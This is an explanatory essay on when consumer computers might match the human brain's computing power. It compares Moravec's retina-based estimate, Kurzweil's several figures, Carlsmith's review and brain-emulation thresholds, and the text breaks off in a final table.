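# When will a consumer computer match the human brain? Moravec's estimate, Kurzweil's estimate and the petaflop threshold

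## Computer speed, brain activity and the argument that joins them

Since the 1970s, a handful of computer scientists and futurists have tried to work out when an affordable computer will match the human brain. Their method has changed little. They estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, then use the falling price of computing to project when an ordinary buyer will be able to afford a machine that fast. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated about 10^14 operations per second by scaling up from the retina. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil prefers about 10^16, and many later writers have settled on 10^15, or one petaflop.

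In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs to give a computer stereoscopic vision, but his mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to run them in real time. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reasoned that matching the whole nervous system would take an even faster computer, and he tried to work out how much faster.

### Instructions and floating-point operations

A processor runs a program one instruction after another, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, comparing two values, or jumping to another part of the program. Moravec measured speed in an older unit, MIPS, or million instructions per second. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second.

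A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of floating-point numbers. A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, much as a scientist writes 6.02 × 10^23. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s and a petaflop is 10^15. Someone doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to do what a petaflop machine does in one second.

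Forecasters often treat one instruction as one FLOP, which is only roughly right. On an early computer, one floating-point multiplication could take several instructions, while a later chip can finish several multiplications in one clock cycle. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains into software, compares machines' ratings in the two units across several decades. The ratings rise together (their logarithms correlate at 0.79), but the ratio between them varies by a factor of a hundred or more. Moravec's and Kurzweil's thresholds also differ by a factor of a hundred, so a small difference between thresholds in different units means little.

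### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving signals, through branching fibres called dendrites, and sending them, along a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it, and incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. If it rises to a certain level, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. The far end of the axon splits into many branches, each ending at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and open channels in the second neuron, raising or lowering its voltage. Neuroscientists call the size of this change the synapse's weight. Weights change with use, and those changes probably account for much of learning.

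The usual count of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to four men's brains that Azevedo and colleagues analysed in 2009, compared it with a later count from five elderly women, and concluded that the data support only an average somewhere between 61 and 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters to a forecaster, because synapses are far more numerous and their number is far less certain. Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or about 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

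Firing rates are even harder to estimate. A neuron can fire more than a hundred times a second in bursts, and many older brain estimates assumed an average of about a hundred. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. He gave most weight to the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recording methods may also favour the most active cells, which would make the average rate look higher than it is.

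The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, so roughly 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. To convert this estimate to FLOP/s, somebody has to decide how much arithmetic stands in for one arriving spike. Carlsmith says this conversion does not assume that the brain itself does anything like floating-point arithmetic.

### Three ways to match a brain

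People who agree on every figure so far could still differ by ten orders of magnitude about the threshold, because "matching a brain" can mean at least three things. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the usual estimates at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and attributes even that hundredfold range to a question that "has no canonical answer".

In the loosest sense, a machine matches the brain if it can do the same tasks equally well, by whatever means. One of Carlsmith's example tasks is to read new problems for the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, and produce answers within six hours that would earn a perfect score. Moravec had something close to this sense in mind. His 1998 chart *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* rated people, animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. A human being rates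 100 million MIPS by that standard, although a person working as a computer manages less than one instruction per second.

For this first meaning, Carlsmith finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. An engineer who studied the steel bridge could become confident that 100,000 bricks would do the same job, but would still have no idea of the smallest number that would. Similarly, a threshold based on the brain is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough, and a program that works differently from a brain might need much less.

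In a stricter sense, matching the brain means reproducing the signalling of every neuron. Specialists call such a copy an emulation. It has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation only has to produce the right outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would have the memory, or would report that it was missing.

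An emulation needs more computation because the program has to keep track of every synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second. They give the total as 10^18 FLOP/s, but the product is 10^19, as Carlsmith noticed. Either figure far exceeds the number of spikes arriving each second, mainly because the program updates each synapse every millisecond whether or not a spike has arrived. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, programs that do the arithmetic only when a spike arrives can reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude.

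In the strictest sense, matching the human brain means reproducing the chemistry of one particular person's brain closely enough that the copy keeps that person's memories and skills. John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, thought that a model needs at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to an individual, and probably also needs chemical detail to capture everything that ion channels, messenger molecules and proteins contribute. The roadmap lists, for each level of detail, the year when $1 million of commodity hardware would be fast enough.

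| What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Year, as forecast in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 |
| Spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2042 |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2201 |

The first and fourth rows are 64 years apart because they assume different levels of detail; the hardware trend is the same in every row. Kurzweil gives two figures for the same reason. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he considers 10^16 calculations per second sufficient to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions, and about 10^19 sufficient to copy its neural components.

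Forecasts about consumer computers nearly always concern the first meaning. A petaflop desktop computer would not bring anyone much closer to copying a person. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a shortage of experimental data as the main barrier to that, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### From a threshold to a date

Moravec (1998) made the whole argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He wrote that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He then estimated the brain's computing power, extended the hardware trend, and predicted that cheap machines would match that power in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same argument to predict superhuman AI within the first third of this century, treating software as a separate step. The argument has four premises.

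1. A computer that performs N operations per second, with suitable software, can do the work of a human brain.
2. The speed that a consumer's money buys grows at a known rate, and will go on growing at that rate until it reaches N.
3. The rated speed of a consumer device is the right quantity to compare with N.
4. Once consumer devices reach N, human-level abilities follow.

The argument ends by calculating when a home computer would reach a threshold of N operations per second. Suppose that a home computer runs at R operations per second today and that price-performance, the speed a dollar buys, doubles every D years. At a constant price, its speed has to double log2(N/R) times to reach N, which takes D × log2(N/R) years. With R = 10^13 and D = 2, values chosen only to keep the sums easy, it would reach 10^14 in about 7 years, 10^15 in 13 and 10^16 in 20.

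A hundredfold disagreement about N therefore moves the forecast date by only 13 years, which is why forecasters can be so relaxed about its value. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point, writing that exact numbers are not necessary because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years. The logarithm does not make up for choosing the wrong meaning of "matching", though, since with the same R and D, 10^25 FLOP/s is 80 years away.

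The result is more sensitive to the rate of improvement than it looks, because D multiplies everything else. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted trends to the history of ordinary computers, they found that a tenfold gain in speed per dollar took from 3.5 to 8.7 years, depending on the period.

The third premise, that a chip's rated speed shows what it can do in practice, usually goes unstated. The rated speed is peak performance, the speed the chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, but the units sit idle whenever data arrives late. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, peak FLOP/s have roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, has grown only 1.6-fold. A trend line of rated speeds is therefore likely to overstate usable speed by more the further it is extended. Memory can also run out. Carlsmith reports that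 Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights it needed and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

People have disagreed most sharply about the fourth premise, and have done so since the argument was first made. Moravec thought that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient and that the field lacked theory; he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Modern machine learning makes the objection easier to measure. Training a program takes far more computation than running it, so a computer fast enough to run a human-level program may be much too slow to train one. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about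 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train. A petaflop machine at full speed could classify a hundred thousand pictures every second but would need nearly three hours for the training.

It also matters whose computer determines the rate of progress. In a debate with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that if progress depended on the median researcher's machine, a laboratory could, oddly, speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If progress depends instead on the fastest machine available to any researcher, the price of a home computer is the wrong measure. Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million, passed a petaflop in 2008.

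## Moravec's estimate: scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He worked out how much computing robot programs needed to do the retina's job, then scaled the result up to the size of the whole brain. This approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, avoids having to estimate how much arithmetic one synapse is equivalent to. Neuroscientists understood the retina better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and Moravec had spent years writing programs that did something similar with a robot's camera images.

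### From one retina to 10^14

The human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Photoreceptors respond to light, bipolar cells pass their signals on, and ganglion cells combine these signals and send the result down the optic nerve as spikes. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways, so light at one spot changes the signal from the spots around it. As a result, many ganglion cells respond to contrast more than to brightness. One common type fires faster when light hits the centre of its patch of the image, and slower when light hits the ring around the centre. Uniform light has little effect because the two responses largely cancel, but an edge that leaves the centre bright and part of the ring dark makes the cell fire faster. Other ganglion cells respond to movement.

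Moravec treated each ganglion cell as a single detector of edges or motion. His 1998 calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, one per ganglion cell, so the retina makes about a million detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, which comes to 10^8 instructions per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
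4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The 100 instructions came from Moravec's own work on robot vision, and Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) raised the number to "a few hundred", but still put the total for the retina at only "over 1,000 MIPS". Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames, though Moravec knew that they can see a light flicker up to about 50 times a second. With 300 instructions and 50 images, the retina would need fifteen times as much computing. His worry was the last step, from retina to brain, which he called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

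### How the figure grew

Moravec had first estimated the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, by a different method. He estimated how many switching operations the brain performs, compared that with the switching in computer circuits, and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. The computers in AI laboratories were then a million times slower, and people in the field thought his estimate was horribly pessimistic.

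Moravec first based his estimate on the retina in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. As he recalled in 2004, he put the retina's edge and motion detection at 10^9 operations per second and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the brain. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he kept the 10^9 figure but scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The tenfold rise came from this change in scaling, not from any discovery about the eye or vision programs. His forecast date hardly moved, because computers were getting cheaper faster than before.

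Even the 1988 multiplier is larger than the neuron counts imply. Going from 10^9 to 10^13 takes a factor of 10,000, but the brain's 100 billion neurons are only 1,000 times the retina's 100 million. Moravec may have already allowed for neuron size, since Carlsmith quotes a passage from *Mind Children* that describes the retina's neurons as smaller and more tightly packed than average.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that use a million instructions per second to imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole. A computer that only just reached his threshold would therefore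 probably be too slow to simulate a brain cell by cell.

The same division for the retina, 10^9 instructions per second among 100 million neurons, gives ten per second each. Moravec's scaling by volume therefore implies that the average brain neuron does a hundred times the work of a retinal one. That is hard to reconcile with his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, published by the website Edge, in which he supposes that all the brain's neurons work about as hard as those in the visual system.

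### The chess check

Moravec's estimate roughly agreed with his estimate of the brain's memory, and he also checked it against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second on 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a general-purpose machine running at about 3 million MIPS. That is 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, a machine with 1/30 of a brain's power should play about as well as Kasparov, as Deep Blue did.

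Moravec got the 1/30, which nobody had measured, by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the threshold he was trying to check, and then judged that it sounded reasonable. A threshold of 10^13 would have put Kasparov's efficiency at about 1/3, which does look high for a brain that evolved to do other things, but a threshold of 10^15 would have put it at 1/300, which sounds no less reasonable than 1/30. Moravec (1998) adds in *Power and Presence* that "hardly anyone else" could manage Kasparov's efficiency, so the check can accommodate any player by giving weaker ones a lower efficiency.

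The match is at most mild evidence against thresholds well below 10^13, and only if Kasparov was doing something like Deep Blue's search. According to Moravec, the designers did not try to make the machine think like a human. It relied on speed to look ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. If Kasparov found his moves with far less calculation, 3 million MIPS is the computing power Deep Blue's method needed and has little to do with how much his needed.

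### How much larger is the brain?

The factor of 100,000 is the least secure number in the derivation. Moravec's 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness would be 1/30,000 of the brain, so the retina must be much smaller to justify 100,000. A later article by Moravec, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, puts the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that, which he rounds up to 100,000.

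Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose 2010 figures Carlsmith uses, gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which comes to 0.4 grams. This is twenty times Moravec's estimate of its weight, and it cuts the multiplier to about 4,000 and the whole-brain figure to about 4 × 10^12. Most of the disagreement is about area. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes a patch two centimetres wide, which can't be more than 4 square centimetres, while Sarpeshkar's area is 25 square centimetres.

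Weight is also only one way to compare the two tissues. Carlsmith tried five, each starting from Moravec's 10^9 for the retina:

| Scale by | Brain ÷ retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
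| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

Moravec's 10^14 is the highest value that scaling by mass or volume gives and the lowest that scaling by synapses gives. Scaling by synapses is appealing because synapses do so much of the brain's work, but it relies on Sarpeshkar's count of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith doesn't know where Sarpeshkar got that number.

Whether to scale by volume or by neuron count was disputed from the start. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, later an author of the brain emulation roadmap, objected that volume is a poor basis for comparing the retina with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because the two tissues have different structures and constraints. The retina has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

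Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He wrote that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 of them, making it 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, and that Moravec's figure might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small. He got the direction wrong. A multiplier smaller than Moravec's lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 instructions per second, so on this argument Moravec's figure was too large. Sandberg had a separate reason to expect a higher number. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of a hundred or so neurons, and assumed 10^14 links between columns, 100 spikes a second along each link and one instruction per spike. This gives 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's threshold.

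Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and metabolism. He therefore expected brains to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. A neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also rejected Sandberg's spike count, because he thought the final computation matters and "the fuss in doing it" does not. He had changed his mind, since his own figure from the 1970s was a count of that kind.

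Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical, and said he would have used another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He thought the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. Or evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, and 10^14 would be too low.

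Moravec's case for scaling by volume seems stronger than Sandberg's for scaling by neuron count, because neurons vary so much in size. But if evolution economises on materials and metabolism, energy use should be at least as good a guide as volume, and the energy row gives a figure 25 times lower than Moravec's. That figure doesn't settle the matter, because Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from his own, higher estimate of its weight.

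### What the retina does besides edges and motion

Another commentator, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the microtubules inside them. Hughes thought these protein tubes might raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that his comparison starts with what a whole retina achieves, not with neurons, so it includes the contribution of every mechanism that matters, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

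That is a good answer, and the main advantage of the functional method. But the method requires a complete list of what the retina does, and neuroscientists have added a lot to that list. Some ganglion cells fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which compensates for the slowness of the photoreceptors. Some respond when a flash is missing from a regular series. Others fire when an object moves differently from its background, but stay silent when the eye moves, shifting the whole scene. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit, and *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) gives 23 to 32 types for the macaque.

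This doesn't increase the number of detections, because all the types share the same million fibres. The question is whether 100 instructions are enough to compute the signal one fibre should carry.

We can get a rough idea from Meister's review, which argues that one fairly simple model, with different settings, accounts for most of what the different cells do. In the model, each bipolar cell applies a filter to a small part of the image over the last few moments, and negative results usually become zero. Each ganglion cell then sums the weighted outputs of many bipolar cells, sometimes with inhibition from amacrine cells.

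Suppose a ganglion cell collects from 100 bipolar cells, a number chosen only for illustration, and a program updates it 100 times a second. Each input takes three operations per update, a comparison with zero, a multiplication and an addition. The cell then needs 30,000 operations a second, and a million cells need 3 × 10^10, not counting the filters. That is thirty times Moravec's figure for the retina. With his multiplier of 75,000, the brain would need about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, but with the 4,000 that follows from Sarpeshkar's retina, it would need about 10^14, which matches Moravec's estimate. Moravec may have been too low on the retina and too high on the multiplier, by amounts that roughly cancel.

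Virgili and Marre are less satisfied with simple models, because those with a single filter can do well on some artificial stimuli but fail on natural scenes. Models with two layers, much like Meister's bipolar and ganglion stages, can handle still photographs flashed on a screen. Moving natural scenes seem to need at least three layers, and the most successful predictors so far are deep neural networks.

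### Neural-network models of retinal cells

Deep network models of the retina need far more computation than Moravec had in mind. Carlsmith estimated how much two of them use. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at better than 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity. Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate cells with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It captured about 80% of the explainable variation and used roughly 10^8 FLOP/s.

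To turn these figures into an estimate for the whole retina, Carlsmith had to decide how many ganglion cells could share one network. In the salamander network, nearly all the arithmetic happens in the first layer, which every cell uses, so extra cells add almost no computation. He divided the total among 2,500 cells, one for each pixel in the network's 50 × 50 input, and got about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. Dividing it among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment would have given about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the retina, roughly 200 times as much. For the primate network he assumed one cell per network, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

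Scaling up the salamander network with the multipliers in the table gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling up the primate network gives 10^17 to 10^20. Moravec's figure is at least a hundred times lower than any estimate in these ranges.

Carlsmith treats these results as only weak evidence for a higher threshold. He is very unsure what either network would look like at the scale of a whole retina, and he doesn't want to rely on a few studies that he hasn't examined in depth. The size of the networks also reflects their designers' choices, and nobody has shown that a good prediction needs that many operations. He would also be surprised if the functions Moravec left out needed 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as the ones Moravec included. Part of the gap may come from a difference in the task, since a program that finds edges doesn't have to reproduce the spikes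 of a particular cell.

His most persuasive comparison is with ordinary image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the object in a picture, takes in about sixty times as many numbers per image as the salamander network. At ten images a second it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. It probably does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, as well as much that the retina can't do.

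On the other hand, the retinal networks could be too small. They were trained on a narrow range of small black-and-white images, and they leave out adaptation to light. They also predict each cell separately, but a complete model would probably have to reproduce the correlations between cells.

Newer models haven't narrowed the range much. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) applies a different kind of network to the salamander recordings that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used, so it remains unclear how well the results apply to people. Virgili and Marre warn that large networks tend to fit the noise in their training data, and that a model can predict correctly but give the wrong explanation. For example, one deep network reproduced the response to a missing flash, and its makers suggested that it came from bipolar cells with different timing. Later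 work traced the timing to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

*Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding model, designed for a chip that has a small processor at every pixel. The model has separate stages for the retina's layers and is much closer to Meister's than to a deep network. It produces a single stream of spikes, with settings that depend on the type of ganglion cell, so a full retina would need many versions of the model's last stage.

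### Is the retina a fair sample?

Even an exact figure for the retina would not show whether the rest of the brain needs as much computing per gram. The Foresight Institute post notes that the retina is probably highly optimised, that it doesn't learn, and that much of the brain is wiring. It cuts Moravec's estimate by up to a factor of ten, to between 10^13 and 10^14. Optimisation and wiring are reasons to lower the estimate, but the retina's lack of learning is a reason to raise it, because tissue that learns has more to do. Carlsmith considers the retina's low capacity for change an especially important difference. He adds that the cortex is more densely connected and that more of its signals loop back, whereas signals in the retina mostly travel one way.

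Another concern is that neuroscientists may understand the retina because it is simple, in which case an estimate based on it would be low. Meister thinks they understand it because it is self-contained, with a known input and output. Experimenters can keep it working in a dish and stimulate every photoreceptor with patterns of light. It also has more than 100 types of neuron and most of the known neurotransmitters, so it isn't simple. If he is right, the retina is easy to study for reasons that have little to do with how much it computes.

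A sample from deeper in the brain would be more typical than the retina, but the computation needed to imitate it is harder to estimate. Carlsmith tried the visual cortex, using image-recognition networks as the imitation. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that a model built on such a network could explain about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in monkeys. That result covers only 166 of the 307 neurons they recorded. They discarded the other 141 because the images explained less than 15% of the variation in their firing. In mice, V1 activity also varies with the animal's movements and with where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. Nobody knows what share of V1's work an image-recognition network does, or therefore how far to scale up the network's computation to match V1.

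## Kurzweil's estimates and why they differ from Moravec's

Kurzweil's usual figure, 10^16, is a hundred times Moravec's, although the two men mostly agreed about the brain. Both assumed 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and Kurzweil eventually included Moravec's retina calculation in his own evidence. But Kurzweil has published several figures, from 10^14 up to 10^19, and they are estimates of different things.

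### Counting connections

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. He didn't scale up from a program that imitates part of the brain, as Moravec had done. He multiplied three numbers, which he repeated in a 2001 essay that J. R. Molloy (2001) copied to a mailing list:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16

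The neuron count is the usual one, and 1,000 connections per neuron is at the low end of the usual range. The rate of 200 a second is unusual. It may come from the time a synapse takes to reset, which Kurzweil gives in a later book as about five milliseconds. A synapse that started again as soon as it was ready would work 200 times a second. That is a maximum, and Kurzweil did call his estimate "conservatively high" in the 2001 essay, but he seems to have thought that synapses work almost all the time. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he described the brain's connections as all computing simultaneously, with "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time".

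Kurzweil counts "calculations per second", but *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), by a blogger who spent much of his career speeding up computer code, calls a calculation "a pretty slippery item". In the 1999 figure, one calculation is whatever a synapse does each time it is active. The 2001 essay assumes that future computers will do these connection calculations on specialised, partly analog circuits, at least a hundred times more cheaply than a Pentium does conventional ones. Hardware for 2 × 10^16 connection calculations per second would then cost no more than hardware for 2 × 10^14 conventional ones, which is only twice Moravec's threshold. But home computers had no such circuits, so this saving doesn't apply when comparing 2 × 10^16 with the rated speed of an ordinary chip.

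### Three regions and a safety margin

By the time of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil had adopted Moravec's method. He took three parts of the brain that researchers had already imitated in software and scaled each one up.

| Part imitated | Operations per second for the part | Multiplied by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (Moravec) | 10^9 | 75,000, by weight | 10^14 |
| Regions that locate sounds (Lloyd Watts) | 10^11 | 1,000, by number of neurons | 10^14 |
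| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10^8 | 10^7, by number of neurons | 10^15 |

Watts, who studies the auditory system, had written software that separates one sound from another, for example in a teleconference. It uses pitch, position and the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. Watts estimated that matching human performance at this takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil says the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain means multiplying by at most a thousand, which gives a total of 10^14 or less. But those regions may well do things that Watts's software doesn't, in which case this total would be too low. The retina estimate has the same weakness.

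The cerebellum helps to control movement. The simulation needed about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, and Kurzweil multiplied that by 10^11 neurons to get 10^15. This assumes that neurons elsewhere need about as much computation as cerebellar ones, which is doubtful because cerebellar neurons are packed unusually tightly. According to the blogger's review, the cerebellum has three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, so it alone would need about 7.5 × 10^14 calculations per second. Scaling by volume, as Moravec preferred, multiplies that by ten and gives 7.5 × 10^15 for the whole brain, which is 7.5 times Kurzweil's estimate from the same simulation.

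Kurzweil thought the agreement among his three estimates corroborated the method, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The retina figure can fall to about 4 × 10^12 if one assumes a heavier retina, and the cerebellum figure can rise to nearly 10^16, so the three estimates could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand.

Kurzweil concluded that 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second would probably be enough to match the function of every brain region. Because scientists had only begun to work out how those regions function, he used "a more conservative figure" of 10^16 for the rest of the book. The tenfold increase is a safety margin and isn't based on a measurement. It has little effect on his forecast because he expected computing power to grow very fast. He reckoned that even a threshold a thousand times too low would delay his predictions by only about eight years.

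The margin matters more when judging whether a particular machine is fast enough. IBM was then building Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer with a projected speed of 3.6 × 10^14 calculations per second. That would have equaled the speed of more than three human brains by Kurzweil's lowest estimate, and about a twenty-eighth of one by the figure he adopted.

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), Kurzweil also used his cautious figure of 10^16 calculations per second to estimate the capacity of all living human brains. Multiplying it by ten billion people gave about 10^26, and he used that total to judge when machines would transform society.

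### The figure for copying a person

Kurzweil's much higher 2005 figure, 10^19, is for copying a particular person, with that person's knowledge and personality. He thought a computer might have to simulate individual neurons and even parts of neurons to do this. In the appendix, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives the calculation:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19

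A transaction here is one signal passing through a synapse. The thousand calculations are meant to cover the complicated way dendrites and other parts of a neuron combine incoming signals.

The first three factors are the 1999 calculation again, with 100 in place of 200. The product of neurons, connections and activity was the whole estimate in 1999, but in 2005 Kurzweil multiplied it by a thousand calculations per event to reach 10^19. The functional estimate, based on the ear, the eye and the cerebellum plus a margin, also happened to be 10^16. That number therefore appears in Kurzweil's work both as a count of synaptic events and as a cautious allowance for imitating what brain regions do.

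His memory estimates differ in the same way. To estimate the memory needed to reproduce the brain's function, he supposed that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of a subject, just as a chess master knows about 100,000 positions. He assumed this was 1 percent of everything the person knows and that each chunk takes a million bits, which gave him 10^13 bits. To estimate the memory needed to copy the brain's connections, he assumed 10,000 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, for a total of 10^18 bits.

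Moravec's memory estimate of one byte per synapse comes to about 8 × 10^14 bits, 80 times what Kurzweil allowed for reproducing the brain's function. But Kurzweil's estimate of the speed needed for the same task is 100 times Moravec's. If Kurzweil had only assumed a larger or more active brain, both of his estimates should have been higher than Moravec's.

### The 2024 figure

Kurzweil appears to have cut his estimate in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The review *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that he now puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, down from 10^16. The reviewer isn't fully reliable, since he converts Kurzweil's old memory figure of 10^13 bits to about 100 gigabytes when it is more than a terabyte. But he gives the 2005 speed correctly and singles out the change in that figure as notable.

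If 10^14 turns out to be too low, Kurzweil expects that computers fast enough to simulate the protein activity in every neuron will follow soon afterwards. He now gives a low estimate and expects any shortfall to be brief, whereas the old approach was to choose a high estimate in advance.

Kurzweil can't have reached the new figure of 10^14 by repeating his 1999 multiplication with the same inputs. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still gives the speed of human neural processing as several hundred cycles per second, and multiplying that by 10^14 synapses would again give more than 10^16. He must either have used a much lower average rate of activity or have relied on functional estimates like Moravec's without the margin. Either change would remove the gap between his estimate and Moravec's.

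### One operation per synapse, or two hundred

A per-synapse comparison makes the difference clearer. Each row below divides a threshold by the 10^14 synapses that both men assumed.

| Threshold | Operations per second | Per synapse, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1 |
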